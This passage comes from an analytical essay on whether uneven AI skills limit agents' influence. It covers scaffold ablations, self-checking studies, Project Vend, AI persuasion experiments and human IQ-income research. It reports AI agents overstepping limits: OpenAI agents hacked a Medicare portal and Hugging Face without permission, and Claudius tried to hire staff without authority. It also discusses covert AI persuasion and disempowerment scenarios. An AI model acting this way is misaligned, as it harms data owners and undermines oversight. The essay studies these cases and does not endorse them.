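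When the leading cause of failure changes, the new leading cause hasn't necessarily got worse. Suppose an agent makes a fatal tool error in 40% of runs and, independently, lacks the common sense to finish in 50%. If the tool error always comes first, a reader will blame tools for 40% of runs and a lack of common sense for only 30%, because some runs end before common sense matters. The other 30% succeed. If a newer model makes tool errors in only 10% of runs, the reader will blame tools for 10% and a lack of common sense for 45%. Lack of common sense is now the leading cause of failure, although its underlying rate is still 50%, and the success rate has risen from 30% to 45%.

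If real agents follow this pattern, each bottleneck delays progress but doesn't cap it permanently, because removing it improves results until the next one takes over. The total delay depends on how many weaknesses the current one hides and how hard they are to fix. *The Horizon Gap* cites some evidence that they get harder. In a comparison of three older models, the weakest got 66% of answers right at first and corrected 26.8% of its errors without outside help, while the strongest got 94% right but corrected only 16.7% of its errors. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes.

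To test this properly, researchers would have to run several generations of models on the same tasks and label the failures the same way. They would also have to measure common sense in the weaker models directly, for example by giving them the correct tool results and seeing whether they could finish the tasks.

### Frequent errors and useful repairs

Counting errors only in failed runs can make a harmless habit look like a cause of failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an earlier study of failures in teams of agents, which found that failures to verify work were also frequent in successful runs. They give a clearer example from their own analysis of a safety benchmark, where 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent through responses from outside services. Because 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way, the first figure is not evidence that agents are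 especially vulnerable to attacks through those responses.

A real cause of failure may still be the wrong one to fix first. In the example of the agent with poor tool use and poor common sense, 40% of runs are labelled as tool failures and 30% as common-sense failures. Yet perfect tool use would raise the success rate from 30% to 50%, while perfect common sense would raise it to 60%. Tool failures are the more common label only because tool errors come earlier in the run. To find which skill limits the agent most, researchers have to supply a missing skill and run the agent again.

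## Experiments that supply the missing skill

These experiments keep the model the same, give it one ability it lacked, and measure how much its results improve. A large improvement shows both that the weakness was limiting the agent and that something outside the model can make up for it. A small improvement is harder to interpret, because the substitute may have been poor or another weakness may have stopped the agent soon afterwards. TasteVal used the same logic when it gave every model the same coding agent.

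### One model, two kinds of memory

In September 2026 ARC Prize, the group behind the ARC-AGI tests, compared two setups for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games. In the standard setup, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises older material in long histories instead of dropping it. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the other. Those two runs used different levels of reasoning effort, so the table compares the setups at each level.

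| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept and history compacted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With notes only, Astra generally did better when it thought longer about each move. With the better memory, extra thinking made almost no difference. More reasoning therefore made up for only part of the missing memory, and at greater expense. At maximum effort, the notes-only run cost $26,098, while the run with better memory cost $17,332.

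The test scores each level by dividing the typical human's number of actions by the agent's and squaring the result, so the scores are not the share of games solved. An agent that finished every level but needed 26% more actions than the typical human would score about 63%. Some of Astra's gain may therefore come from finishing levels in fewer actions.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output. The official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI fixed the two problems one after the other but published scores only for both fixes together, so the scores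 don't show which mattered more. In the bottom row of the table, Astra's score rose by more than 60 points even though it did no private reasoning and so presumably had little to preserve. This hints that preserving reasoning isn't the only thing that matters.

Both comparisons restored something that OpenAI's models have in ordinary use. They show how much a single missing ability can limit a model, but they don't show that a scaffold can supply an ability the developer never managed to build.

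The standard setup also comes close to a test for a strict cap, because its memory restriction stayed in place while the models improved. OpenAI gives official scores of 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra then reached 62.7%. That rise shows no sign of a hard cap, though there could still be one above 62.7%. Astra seems to have coped partly by taking better notes. It invented a compact shorthand for objects, rules and unfinished plans, using a strong skill to compensate for a weak one.

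### Claudius gets better tools and a manager

The second phase of Project Vend, the office shop run by the agent Claudius, was an attempt to supply several of the agent's missing skills in a real business. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that weekly losses became rare. By the end, the shop had machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before answering. This made prices higher and waits longer, but also more realistic. Claudius also got a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed the purchase price of each item. The inventory system addressed a weakness from the first phase, when Claudius had sold goods below cost.

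Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets and approve financial decisions, but this helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite Cash.

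Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks this is why they shared many blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. A staff member then told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. Clothius, another new agent that designed custom merchandise, worked out better. Anthropic attributes this to its clearly separate job, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drinks.

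It is unclear from this phase which change caused the improvement. Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 while also changing the tools and instructions, and customers had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. Running the old model with the new tools, and the new model with the old ones, would have separated the two main explanations. People also still stocked the shelves and helped the agents out of trouble with customers.

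### Adding one thing at a time

Researchers can isolate causes better with an ablation study, which adds or removes one part of a system and leaves the rest unchanged. Several studies have done this with memory. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a log of everything that had happened in a game. *HyMem* (2026) removed memory management from an agent that researches difficult questions. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) added a memory system with nothing useful in it yet, to test whether the software alone helped.

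Other studies tested planning and checking. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) gave customer service agents written plans and a control group the same number of shuffled words from the shop's policy. *OneDayAgent* (2026) tested breaking up tasks and checking the results, separately and together. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) added a plain checker to an agent that uses websites.

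| Study | What the agent gained | Work | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Full log | ARC-AGI-3 games | +18.0 |
| Fox and colleagues | Full log | NetHack, best of five games | +11.0 |
| *HyMem* | Memory management | General assistant questions | +18.6 |
| *HyMem* | Memory management | Online research questions | +9.0 |
| *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* | Empty memory system | Simulated retail service | No measurable change |
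| Zhang and colleagues | Written plans | Simulated retail service | +7.2 |
| *OneDayAgent* | Task breakdown | Everyday office tasks | +3.3 |
| *OneDayAgent* | Checking | Everyday office tasks | +3.3 |
| *OneDayAgent* | Both | Everyday office tasks | +5.0 |
| *Let's Think in Two Steps* | Plain checker | Website tasks | +1 |

Memory has the largest effects, but only where the work depends on the past. In NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent, the log helped modestly in the first game and much more once the agent had earlier deaths to learn from. The log made little difference in ARC-AGI-3 games where the current board shows most of what a player needs to know. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) found that removing a household agent's memory of past events barely changed how many goals it completed, though the agent took hundreds more steps to get around. Removing its planner cut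 goal completion by 18.6%.

A supplied memory also does little for an agent that cannot search it. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when Fox and colleagues let it read the log but not search it or analyse it with code. An agent with a full set of tools but no log scored 24.0%, and one with both scored 41.2%. Once the model had the log, its own notes added almost nothing, since deleting them after every turn lowered the score by half a point.

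The gains from planning and checking in *OneDayAgent* overlap. If the two fixed separate problems, together they should have added at least 6.6 points, but they added 5.0. A checker would presumably have caught some of the mistakes that a good plan prevents. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, though.

People wrote the plans that Zhang and colleagues tested, so the experiment supplied human judgement and is limited evidence of what agents can do alone. Plans that the models wrote for themselves gave mixed results. The human-written plans helped most on the more complex tasks, where the gain was 13 points, compared with 2 on the simpler ones. The 90% interval for the overall gain runs from about 1 to 13 points. In a looser comparison, an agent with added planning, checking, repair and memory succeeded slightly less often than the bare agent and cost about five times as much.

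More elaborate scaffolds don't reliably help stronger models either. METR (2026) compared its own fairly simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their models. Neither product gave Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 a significantly longer time horizon. A to-do list can give a model a plan without giving it the judgement to abandon that plan. In one run with Claude Code, Opus identified its solution as weak at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway.

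### Checkers that share the mistake

Agents almost always check their work, but their checks often fail. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined ten agents on command-line tasks. After reaching a complete solution, the agents checked it more than 99% of the time. They detected 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those they detected, so they fixed roughly 30% of all wrong solutions. When a check found no problem, the solution was right only about half the time.

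Training can improve a model's ability to check and repair its own work. Luo and colleagues had a stronger model take over after weaker models produced their first complete solution, then trained the weaker models on how it checked and repaired that solution. The weaker models' success rates rose by 10 to 17 percentage points.

A second copy of the same model is an imperfect substitute for an outside checker. In the customer service experiment, a checker running on the agent's own model rejected 61% of the wrong results, but also 17% of the right ones. It ran only after the agent had finished, so it could flag a mistaken refund but not reverse it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images, with the source of each answer hidden. Even after adjusting for each checker's overall leniency, models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own.

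In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model caught 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

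Comparing several attempts reveals errors only where the attempts differ, so *VeriHarness* (2026) adds a separate challenger that questions the points on which they all agree.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often missed errors in their own output that they could catch when someone else presented them. Forcing the model to write a word that signals a correction removed 89% of this blind spot on average. The models tested are old, but the result suggests that a model can seem to lack a skill when it has the ability but doesn't habitually use it.

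Anthropic has also described how one of its engineers added a planner and a checker to Claude Opus 4.5 to build whole applications. Opus alone produced a game maker whose games did not respond to the controls. With the planner and checker, it produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. The checker needed several rounds of human tuning because early versions found real faults but approved the work anyway. With Opus 4.6, the checker became unnecessary for easier tasks. This is consistent with a temporary weakness, although the comparison rests on a few applications and one engineer's impressions.

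### People as the missing skill

An agent can also get the missing skill from a person, one of the four escapes from a weak link. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a clear success, moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. The old program had about 535,000 lines, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising.

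Sumner mostly supplied organisation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner banned slow commands and, when progress was still too slow, split the work between four groups of 16 Claude agents. Each change went through two adversarial reviews. The first full version did not compile, and Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors. Willison (2026) puts the cost of using the model at about $165,000 at public prices, and notes that Claude Code has run on the new version since June and that hardly anyone noticed.

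Rewrites suit agents unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Ordinary development requires more decisions about what to build, and Claude handled these less well when Anthropic's engineer had it build new applications. Without a planner, it started building at once, and the applications had fewer features than those it built with one.

Whether human help increases an agent's own influence depends on what the person supplies. Luna and Mona hired staff to do physical work and kept making the business decisions, so the help let them direct more. In the Bun project, Sumner chose to change programming languages, set how the agents should work and decided whether to use the result. The agents' code reached a great many computers, but the agents gained no money and no say over the next project.

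The division was less clear in the details. Just to read the old code in 11 ten-hour days, Sumner would have had to get through more than one line a second. The agents must have made thousands of small choices that no person examined closely. A supervisor in that position can still stop the work or throw it away, but has to rely on tests and other agents to know when. The more often a person approves work they can't judge, the more the agent is making the real decisions.

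### Knowing what to hire for

An agent must notice that it lacks a skill before it can buy that skill. Physical gaps are easy to notice, since an agent with no body can infer that it needs someone to stock the shelves. A gap in judgement is harder because the agent has to use the same poor judgement to find it.

Agents often have evidence of a mistake but don't act on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used Claude to label 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly older systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Restoring an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs, because in most of the others the agents would have followed the same faulty plan again.

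Imperfect self-knowledge can still be very useful. Suppose an agent gets 50 of 100 jobs right alone and can pay a person who always fixes the rest. If its checks are as good as those Luo and colleagues measured, it would flag about 31 of the 50 wrong jobs and 5 of the right ones. Paying for help on those 36 jobs would raise its success rate from 50% to 81%. Paying for help on the other 64 would fix only 19 more. The agent should therefore ask every time if help is cheap, but it can do fairly well by relying on its own checks if help is expensive.

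That calculation applies to work such as programming, where a test can reveal a mistake within minutes. A shopkeeper who orders the wrong stock has no such test. An agent that notices a gap may also fill it badly. When a colleague told Claudius that people were stealing from its fridge, it tried to hire that colleague as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to employ anyone, and the wage was well below California's legal minimum.

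## Influence through one strong skill, or by permission

A missing skill doesn't matter if the agent's goal never requires it. Running a shop takes many different skills, but breaking into a computer network or talking someone into a donation may take only a few. AI systems can also gain influence without seeking it, because people hand them work and decisions. Both routes fit the more alarming of Google DeepMind's two hypotheses, that very strong skills could matter long before general competence. Together they are the strongest argument against a cap on influence.

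### Breaking into networks

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. Nobody had deliberately planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed in every attempt. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April, when Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute.

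The test was easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs 5% of the time.

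The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At that price, an agent can afford to fail often. If defenders stopped 98% of its attempts, each success would still cost only about $2,500, though every failure could alert the defenders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

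Even the institute's easier network took 32 steps to compromise, so small errors should compound. Researchers found that poor planning and failure to recover from mistakes were among the main weaknesses of older agents, but these didn't stop the two Astra models. One likely reason is that an agent attacking a computer can usually tell at once whether a step has worked. Hacking is therefore more a bundle of skills in one domain than a single skill. These models seem to have no crippling weakness in that domain, at least when nobody is actively defending the network.

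### Two real intrusions

An OpenAI agent has also broken into a real government system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards that public models usually have. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

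OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, obtained login details or set up continuing access. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that the prime minister believed the agent had not accessed any personal information. So the agent gained some data for one research task but, as far as anyone knows, nothing lasting.

This doesn't show that the agent couldn't have gained more. OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September, 83 days after it happened, in an email that the agency overlooked for another day and a half. During those 12 weeks, nobody at the agency was trying to keep the agent out. The agent presumably had no use for the portal once it had the data, so its goal, rather than its skill, may explain why it gained no more.

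In another case, the victim did notice. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government intelligence and cyber security agency, described an OpenAI test of hacking ability in which several models got into Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share their work. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, citing people familiar with the investigation, reports that the intrusion went on for days. Others contained the threat, cutting off the models' access, and alerted the FBI well before OpenAI noticed.

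GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, never beat the institute's hardest network, so failing that test is weak evidence that an agent can't break into real organisations. However, an unreleased prototype also took part and may have done most of the work.

An agent would need more than hacking skill to turn stolen access into lasting influence. It would have to stay hidden or move what it took beyond its victims' reach, and then find a use for it. Neither case tested whether an agent could do this.

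### Persuading people who are already listening

Persuasion may need even fewer skills than hacking. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text chat with a persuader, without being told whether the persuader was an AI or a human.

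The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than they did.

In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After a chat, each participant could give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. However, the canvassers had to type, which may have suited them less than talking.

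Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. In the policy debates, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

The number of factual claims a persuader made strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were also poor at noticing when their partner made things up. Here, a strength almost completely compensates for a weakness. An agent that is too sure of doubtful facts would lose money as a trader, but it would be only slightly less persuasive in conversations like these.

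However, the researchers recruited the AI's audience, while agents usually have to find their own. Participants earned about £12 an hour, so a ten-minute chat cost about £2, more than nine times the average extra donation it produced. Across the 1,528 people who talked to it, the AI raised roughly £325 more than neutral chats would have. The AI Village agents, who had to attract their own donors, raised $510 in their 2026 fundraiser. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that identity checks limit whom an AI can reach, and that reach can matter more than persuasiveness.

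The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy debates, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. To have lasting influence, an agent would have to keep talking to people.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a longer experiment that found much weaker persuasion. The researchers built a chatbot and paid American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The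 other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's view.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point (95% interval -1.6 to 3.7), while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points.

The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered the topic, even though Velez and colleagues added features to encourage talk about the economy. The argument also had little effect on the people it did reach. Adjusting for exposure doubled the effect on a broader attitude scale, but the result was still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in a typical open one.

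Timing may explain part of the remaining gap, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. Among people whose chats had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, covert argument had an adjusted effect about two fifths as large as that of the open conversation. But these people may also have differed from the rest in ways other than timing.

The study doesn't settle whether agents are poor at long campaigns, because the chatbot didn't plan one. Velez and colleagues chose the strategy and gave the chatbot a fixed instruction to mention the topic in passing, at most once in a relevant conversation. The chatbot could not contact people first, switch to open argument or use the weekly surveys to learn which approach was working. A human campaigner under the same restrictions would probably have achieved little too. To test long-horizon judgement, researchers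 would have to give an agent only the goal and let it decide whom to approach, how openly to argue and when to return. They would also need human campaigners with the same freedom for comparison.

An agent that tried to persuade more forcefully might lose its audience before it changed many minds. Even with the restrained instruction, people in the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

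A small effect can still change many votes if the audience is large. If the 1-point estimate is right, covert argument with 10 million users would change about as many votes as open conversations with 480,000. Only a very popular chatbot has 10 million users, and usually the developer attracts them rather than the model.

### Influence that people grant

More than a billion people use AI, and it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Companies marketed the chatbots, and engineers handed over the coding because it saved them time, so the models didn't have to find users or bid for work themselves. An AI system can therefore affect many people while it is still bad at running a shop.

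*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could go much further without any coordinated power-seeking by AI. Competition would push companies and governments to replace people wherever machines did better, because those that refused would lose to those that agreed. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would then have less reason to serve its citizens. The argument is theoretical, and its full version assumes that AI becomes more competitive than people in almost every role, so most of today's weaknesses would have to disappear first. A partial version requires only that AI be better at the roles it takes over.

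Not all of this is the agent's own influence. An agent can have a large effect on the world without directing any resources, and it can direct resources that it would lose as soon as people objected.

| Case | Effect on the world | What the agent directed | What it could keep if people objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach | A government taskforce and a review | Some non-public data | Nothing known |
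| Hugging Face intrusion | An FBI alert | Access for several days | Nothing known |
| Donation chats | About £325 more for a charity | Nothing | Nothing |
| Bun rewrite | A new version of a widely used tool | Thousands of small coding choices | Nothing |
| Luna's shop | Jobs and press coverage | Money, staff and suppliers | Nothing |

The last column could change if objecting put people at a serious disadvantage. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, described such a world in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, 2025). In her scenario, people are "CEOs on paper" but have to let AI make the decisions because every competitor does. Any one company could still overrule its AI, but it would fall behind its competitors.

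Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects companies to depend on AI in this way but doubts that this dependence is a safety risk. He compares it to their dependence on the internet. But a company that can't operate without the internet still chooses its own strategy, while the companies in Cotra's example have handed that choice over.

Even then, the AI's developer might gain more influence than the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies behind persuasive models could decide which positions their models argue for. As long as customers can switch to a rival model, no model is guaranteed to keep making the decisions people have given it.

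### Do institutions set the pace?

Cotra and Narayanan mainly debated a rival explanation for AI's limited influence, that the outside world holds it back more than its own weaknesses do. Narayanan argues that AI agents must learn to handle unusual situations inside real organisations, which takes time. The harm an error can do also matters. In Narayanan's experience in 2025, AI research tools were more useful than shopping agents, because a research tool only writes a report while a shopping agent spends money.

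In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects on society will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They don't regard such barriers as permanent, and ask how drug testing could become faster. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal" technologies.

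If this view is right, an agent with no weak skills would also gain influence slowly, so the low incomes of today's agents would be poor evidence that jaggedness caps their influence. If institutions rather than jaggedness are the main limit, giving an agent accounts and permissions should help it a lot, and improving its weakest skill should help only a little.

The evidence so far doesn't clearly favour either explanation. Luna and Mona had premises, staff and a budget but lost money, so a lack of permission can't be the whole problem. But login errors and bot checks kept Saul, the agent in charge of the GutCheck app, from reaching most of its potential customers.

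Kapoor and colleagues' claim is also about society as a whole. An agent can gain a lot of influence in one company that trusts it while most others are still deciding whether to use it.

Competition also limits an AI agent's influence, and better skills may not remove that limit. Narayanan questions whether running a successful company is a fixed ability, because success requires an edge over rivals, and rivals can use copies of the same model. Cotra adds that an AI starting a business alone would have to compete with teams of people and AI. People on those teams can cover for the AI's weak skills, but a lone agent has nobody to do so, which makes a jagged profile a bigger disadvantage than it appears from benchmarks.

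### Getting round the barriers

A strong enough skill can get an agent past some of these barriers. The Medicare agent retrieved the non-public data without permission to see it. An agent can also gain permission through persuasion, as Saul did when it talked the founder of a support group into posting its message.

Cotra similarly argues that regulation and cautious customers may delay AI automation of the last jobs by decades, but that one place without these limits is enough for a first disaster. People who use AI illegally are not held back by either.

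Narayanan agrees that massive risks will arrive before full automation, and would respond by strengthening other barriers, such as identity checks. In 2025 Narayanan thought cybersecurity was in fairly good shape, because defenders can also automate their search for weaknesses. Evidence that the advantage was shifting to attackers would count against this view. The institute's December result came from a network with no active defenders, so it isn't quite that evidence. A better test would resemble the contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran about a decade ago, in which automated systems had seconds to defend themselves against one another.

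Some barriers are much easier to get around than others. A skilled agent may be able to break into a portal or persuade a hesitant official, but it can't make patients respond to a drug sooner. It could shorten a clinical trial only by finding other evidence that regulators would accept.

An agent that gets round a barrier can also prompt people to strengthen it against later agents. After the Medicare breach, Australia set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. Information Age reports that the case has strengthened the government's push for an AI safety law in 2027. Hackenburg and colleagues expect online platforms to tighten their security as AI becomes more powerful.

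Institutions may be cautious about agents partly because agents are weak at a particular skill. Cotra suggested that agents are unreliable because they lack one or two key abilities, mainly noticing and correcting their own errors and learning from few examples. If so, companies might loosen their restrictions soon after agents gain those abilities. Narayanan thinks the change will probably be slower but concedes that it doesn't logically have to be.

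Cotra also asked what it would mean if AI companies let their own systems lead teams, handle purchasing and move significant sums of money. Narayanan replied that this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. Letting AI write most of the code is a step in that direction, but a company can test code before using it and undo most changes afterwards, whereas it may not be able to recover a payment to the wrong supplier.

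## Human studies of cognitive ability, income and leadership

Companies decide which people may lead teams and spend large sums, and decades of records show how much reasoning ability, one of the strongest skills of current AI models, helps a person get such a position. These results may not carry over to AI agents, which can have far deeper weaknesses than most people with jobs, but people and agents compete in the same markets and need the trust of the same institutions.

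### Test scores and later success

In a typical study, researchers give children or teenagers a reasoning test and look up their education, jobs and income years later. *Childhood Cognitive Ability Predicts Adult Financial Well-Being*, for example, compared people's scores at age 10 with their monthly income 43 years later and found a correlation of 0.24. Because the test comes first, a good job can't have raised the scores. But well-off parents could have improved both the scores and the jobs, so researchers also compare people whose parents had similar education, occupations and incomes.

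*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) includes a 2007 meta-analysis that pooled such studies from 49 data sets, 36 of them American. The table shows its correlations between test scores and education, occupation and income, along with results Strenze collected from other meta-analyses. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in an outcome that test scores account for.

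| Outcome | Correlation with test scores | Share of differences explained |
|---|---|---|
| Level of education | 0.56 | 31% |
| Job performance, as rated by supervisors | 0.53 | 28% |
| Status of occupation | 0.43 | 18% |
| Productivity of a group the person leads | 0.33 | 11% |
| Becoming a group's leader | 0.25 | 6% |
| Income | 0.20 | 4% |
| Popularity in a group | 0.10 | 1% |
| Success in negotiation | 0.07 | 0.5% |

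A correlation of 0.20 is weak. If test scores and incomes both follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people has the higher income about 56% of the time. The higher scorer has more education about 69% of the time. In the studies that Strenze considers most suitable, which tested people before the age of 19 and recorded their success after 29, the correlation with income is slightly higher, at 0.23, but test scores still account for only about 5% of the variation in income.

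The correlations tend to be lower for outcomes that depend more on other people. School resembles a reasoning test, while the result of a negotiation depends partly on the opponent, and income depends on employers and customers. But the meta-analyses used different methods, and the figure for negotiation comes from only five studies with 862 people, so the exact order of the correlations means little.

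Parents' income predicted a person's income as well as test scores did, with a correlation of 0.20. School grades were a much weaker predictor, at 0.09. So reasoning ability is among the better predictors of income, but none of them predicts it well.

The results also depend on when researchers measure income. In Strenze's data, the correlation between test scores and income is 0.01 for people aged 20 to 24 and 0.27 for those aged 30 to 34, presumably because many high scorers are still studying in their early twenties. *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle* (Falch and Sandgren, 2008) avoids this problem by following earnings from age 20 to 65.

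### Higher income, but not more wealth

People who earn more don't necessarily accumulate more wealth. *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich* (Zagorsky, 2007) used a survey that has followed a large group of Americans since 1979. It found that each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, after adjusting for other factors. Someone with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of people, would therefore earn roughly $7,000 to $18,500 more a year than an otherwise similar person with an IQ of 100.

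Zagorsky found no such link with wealth. According to Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), the study covered 7,403 people, who were in their forties by then, and those with below-average scores were about as wealthy as people in similar circumstances with higher scores. Zagorsky said the data could not explain why high scorers' higher incomes had not made them wealthier, but suggested that they might be saving less.

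The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports two other estimates from the study: each extra year of education, beyond a certain point, added more than $2,200 to a person's wealth, and divorce reduced it by more than $28,000. If the estimate for test scores comes from the same calculation, "in similar circumstances" includes having equal education. The estimate would then leave out any wealth that ability brings through education, the outcome ability predicts best.

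People with higher IQ scores were not consistently less likely to have financial trouble. Among people with an IQ of 75 or below, 7.7% had reached the limit on a credit card. The share peaked at 12.1% among those with an IQ of 90, fell to 5.4% at 115, and rose to about 6% above 125. In that top group, 11% had missed a payment. Bankruptcy rates also varied irregularly with IQ. The lowest scorers may have reached their limits less often than people slightly above them because banks gave them fewer cards, in which case their lower rate would reflect restricted access to credit rather than skill.

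### The dispute over a plateau

A weak average effect of cognitive ability on income could hide a strong one among top earners, a small group that controls a great deal of money. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, tested this using records of 59,000 Swedish men whose cognitive ability had been measured in a compulsory military test. Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, it levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean (equivalent to an IQ of about 115), and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

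The slight drop could be chance, because the top 1% of this sample is only about 590 men. In groups of that size, neighbouring percentiles could easily differ by 0.1 standard deviations. The plateau is harder to attribute to chance, since it covers roughly the top tenth of earners, or nearly 6,000 men.

Brown, Wai and Chabris reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good* (2021). They used four studies that had followed a total of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain to test whether extra ability stops helping beyond some point, such as an IQ of 120. They found almost no sign that it does. More ability either went with better outcomes at a fairly steady rate or made almost no difference at any level.

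The two results can both be true because Keuschnigg and colleagues started with people's pay and calculated their average ability, whereas Brown and colleagues started with people's ability and looked at how well they did.

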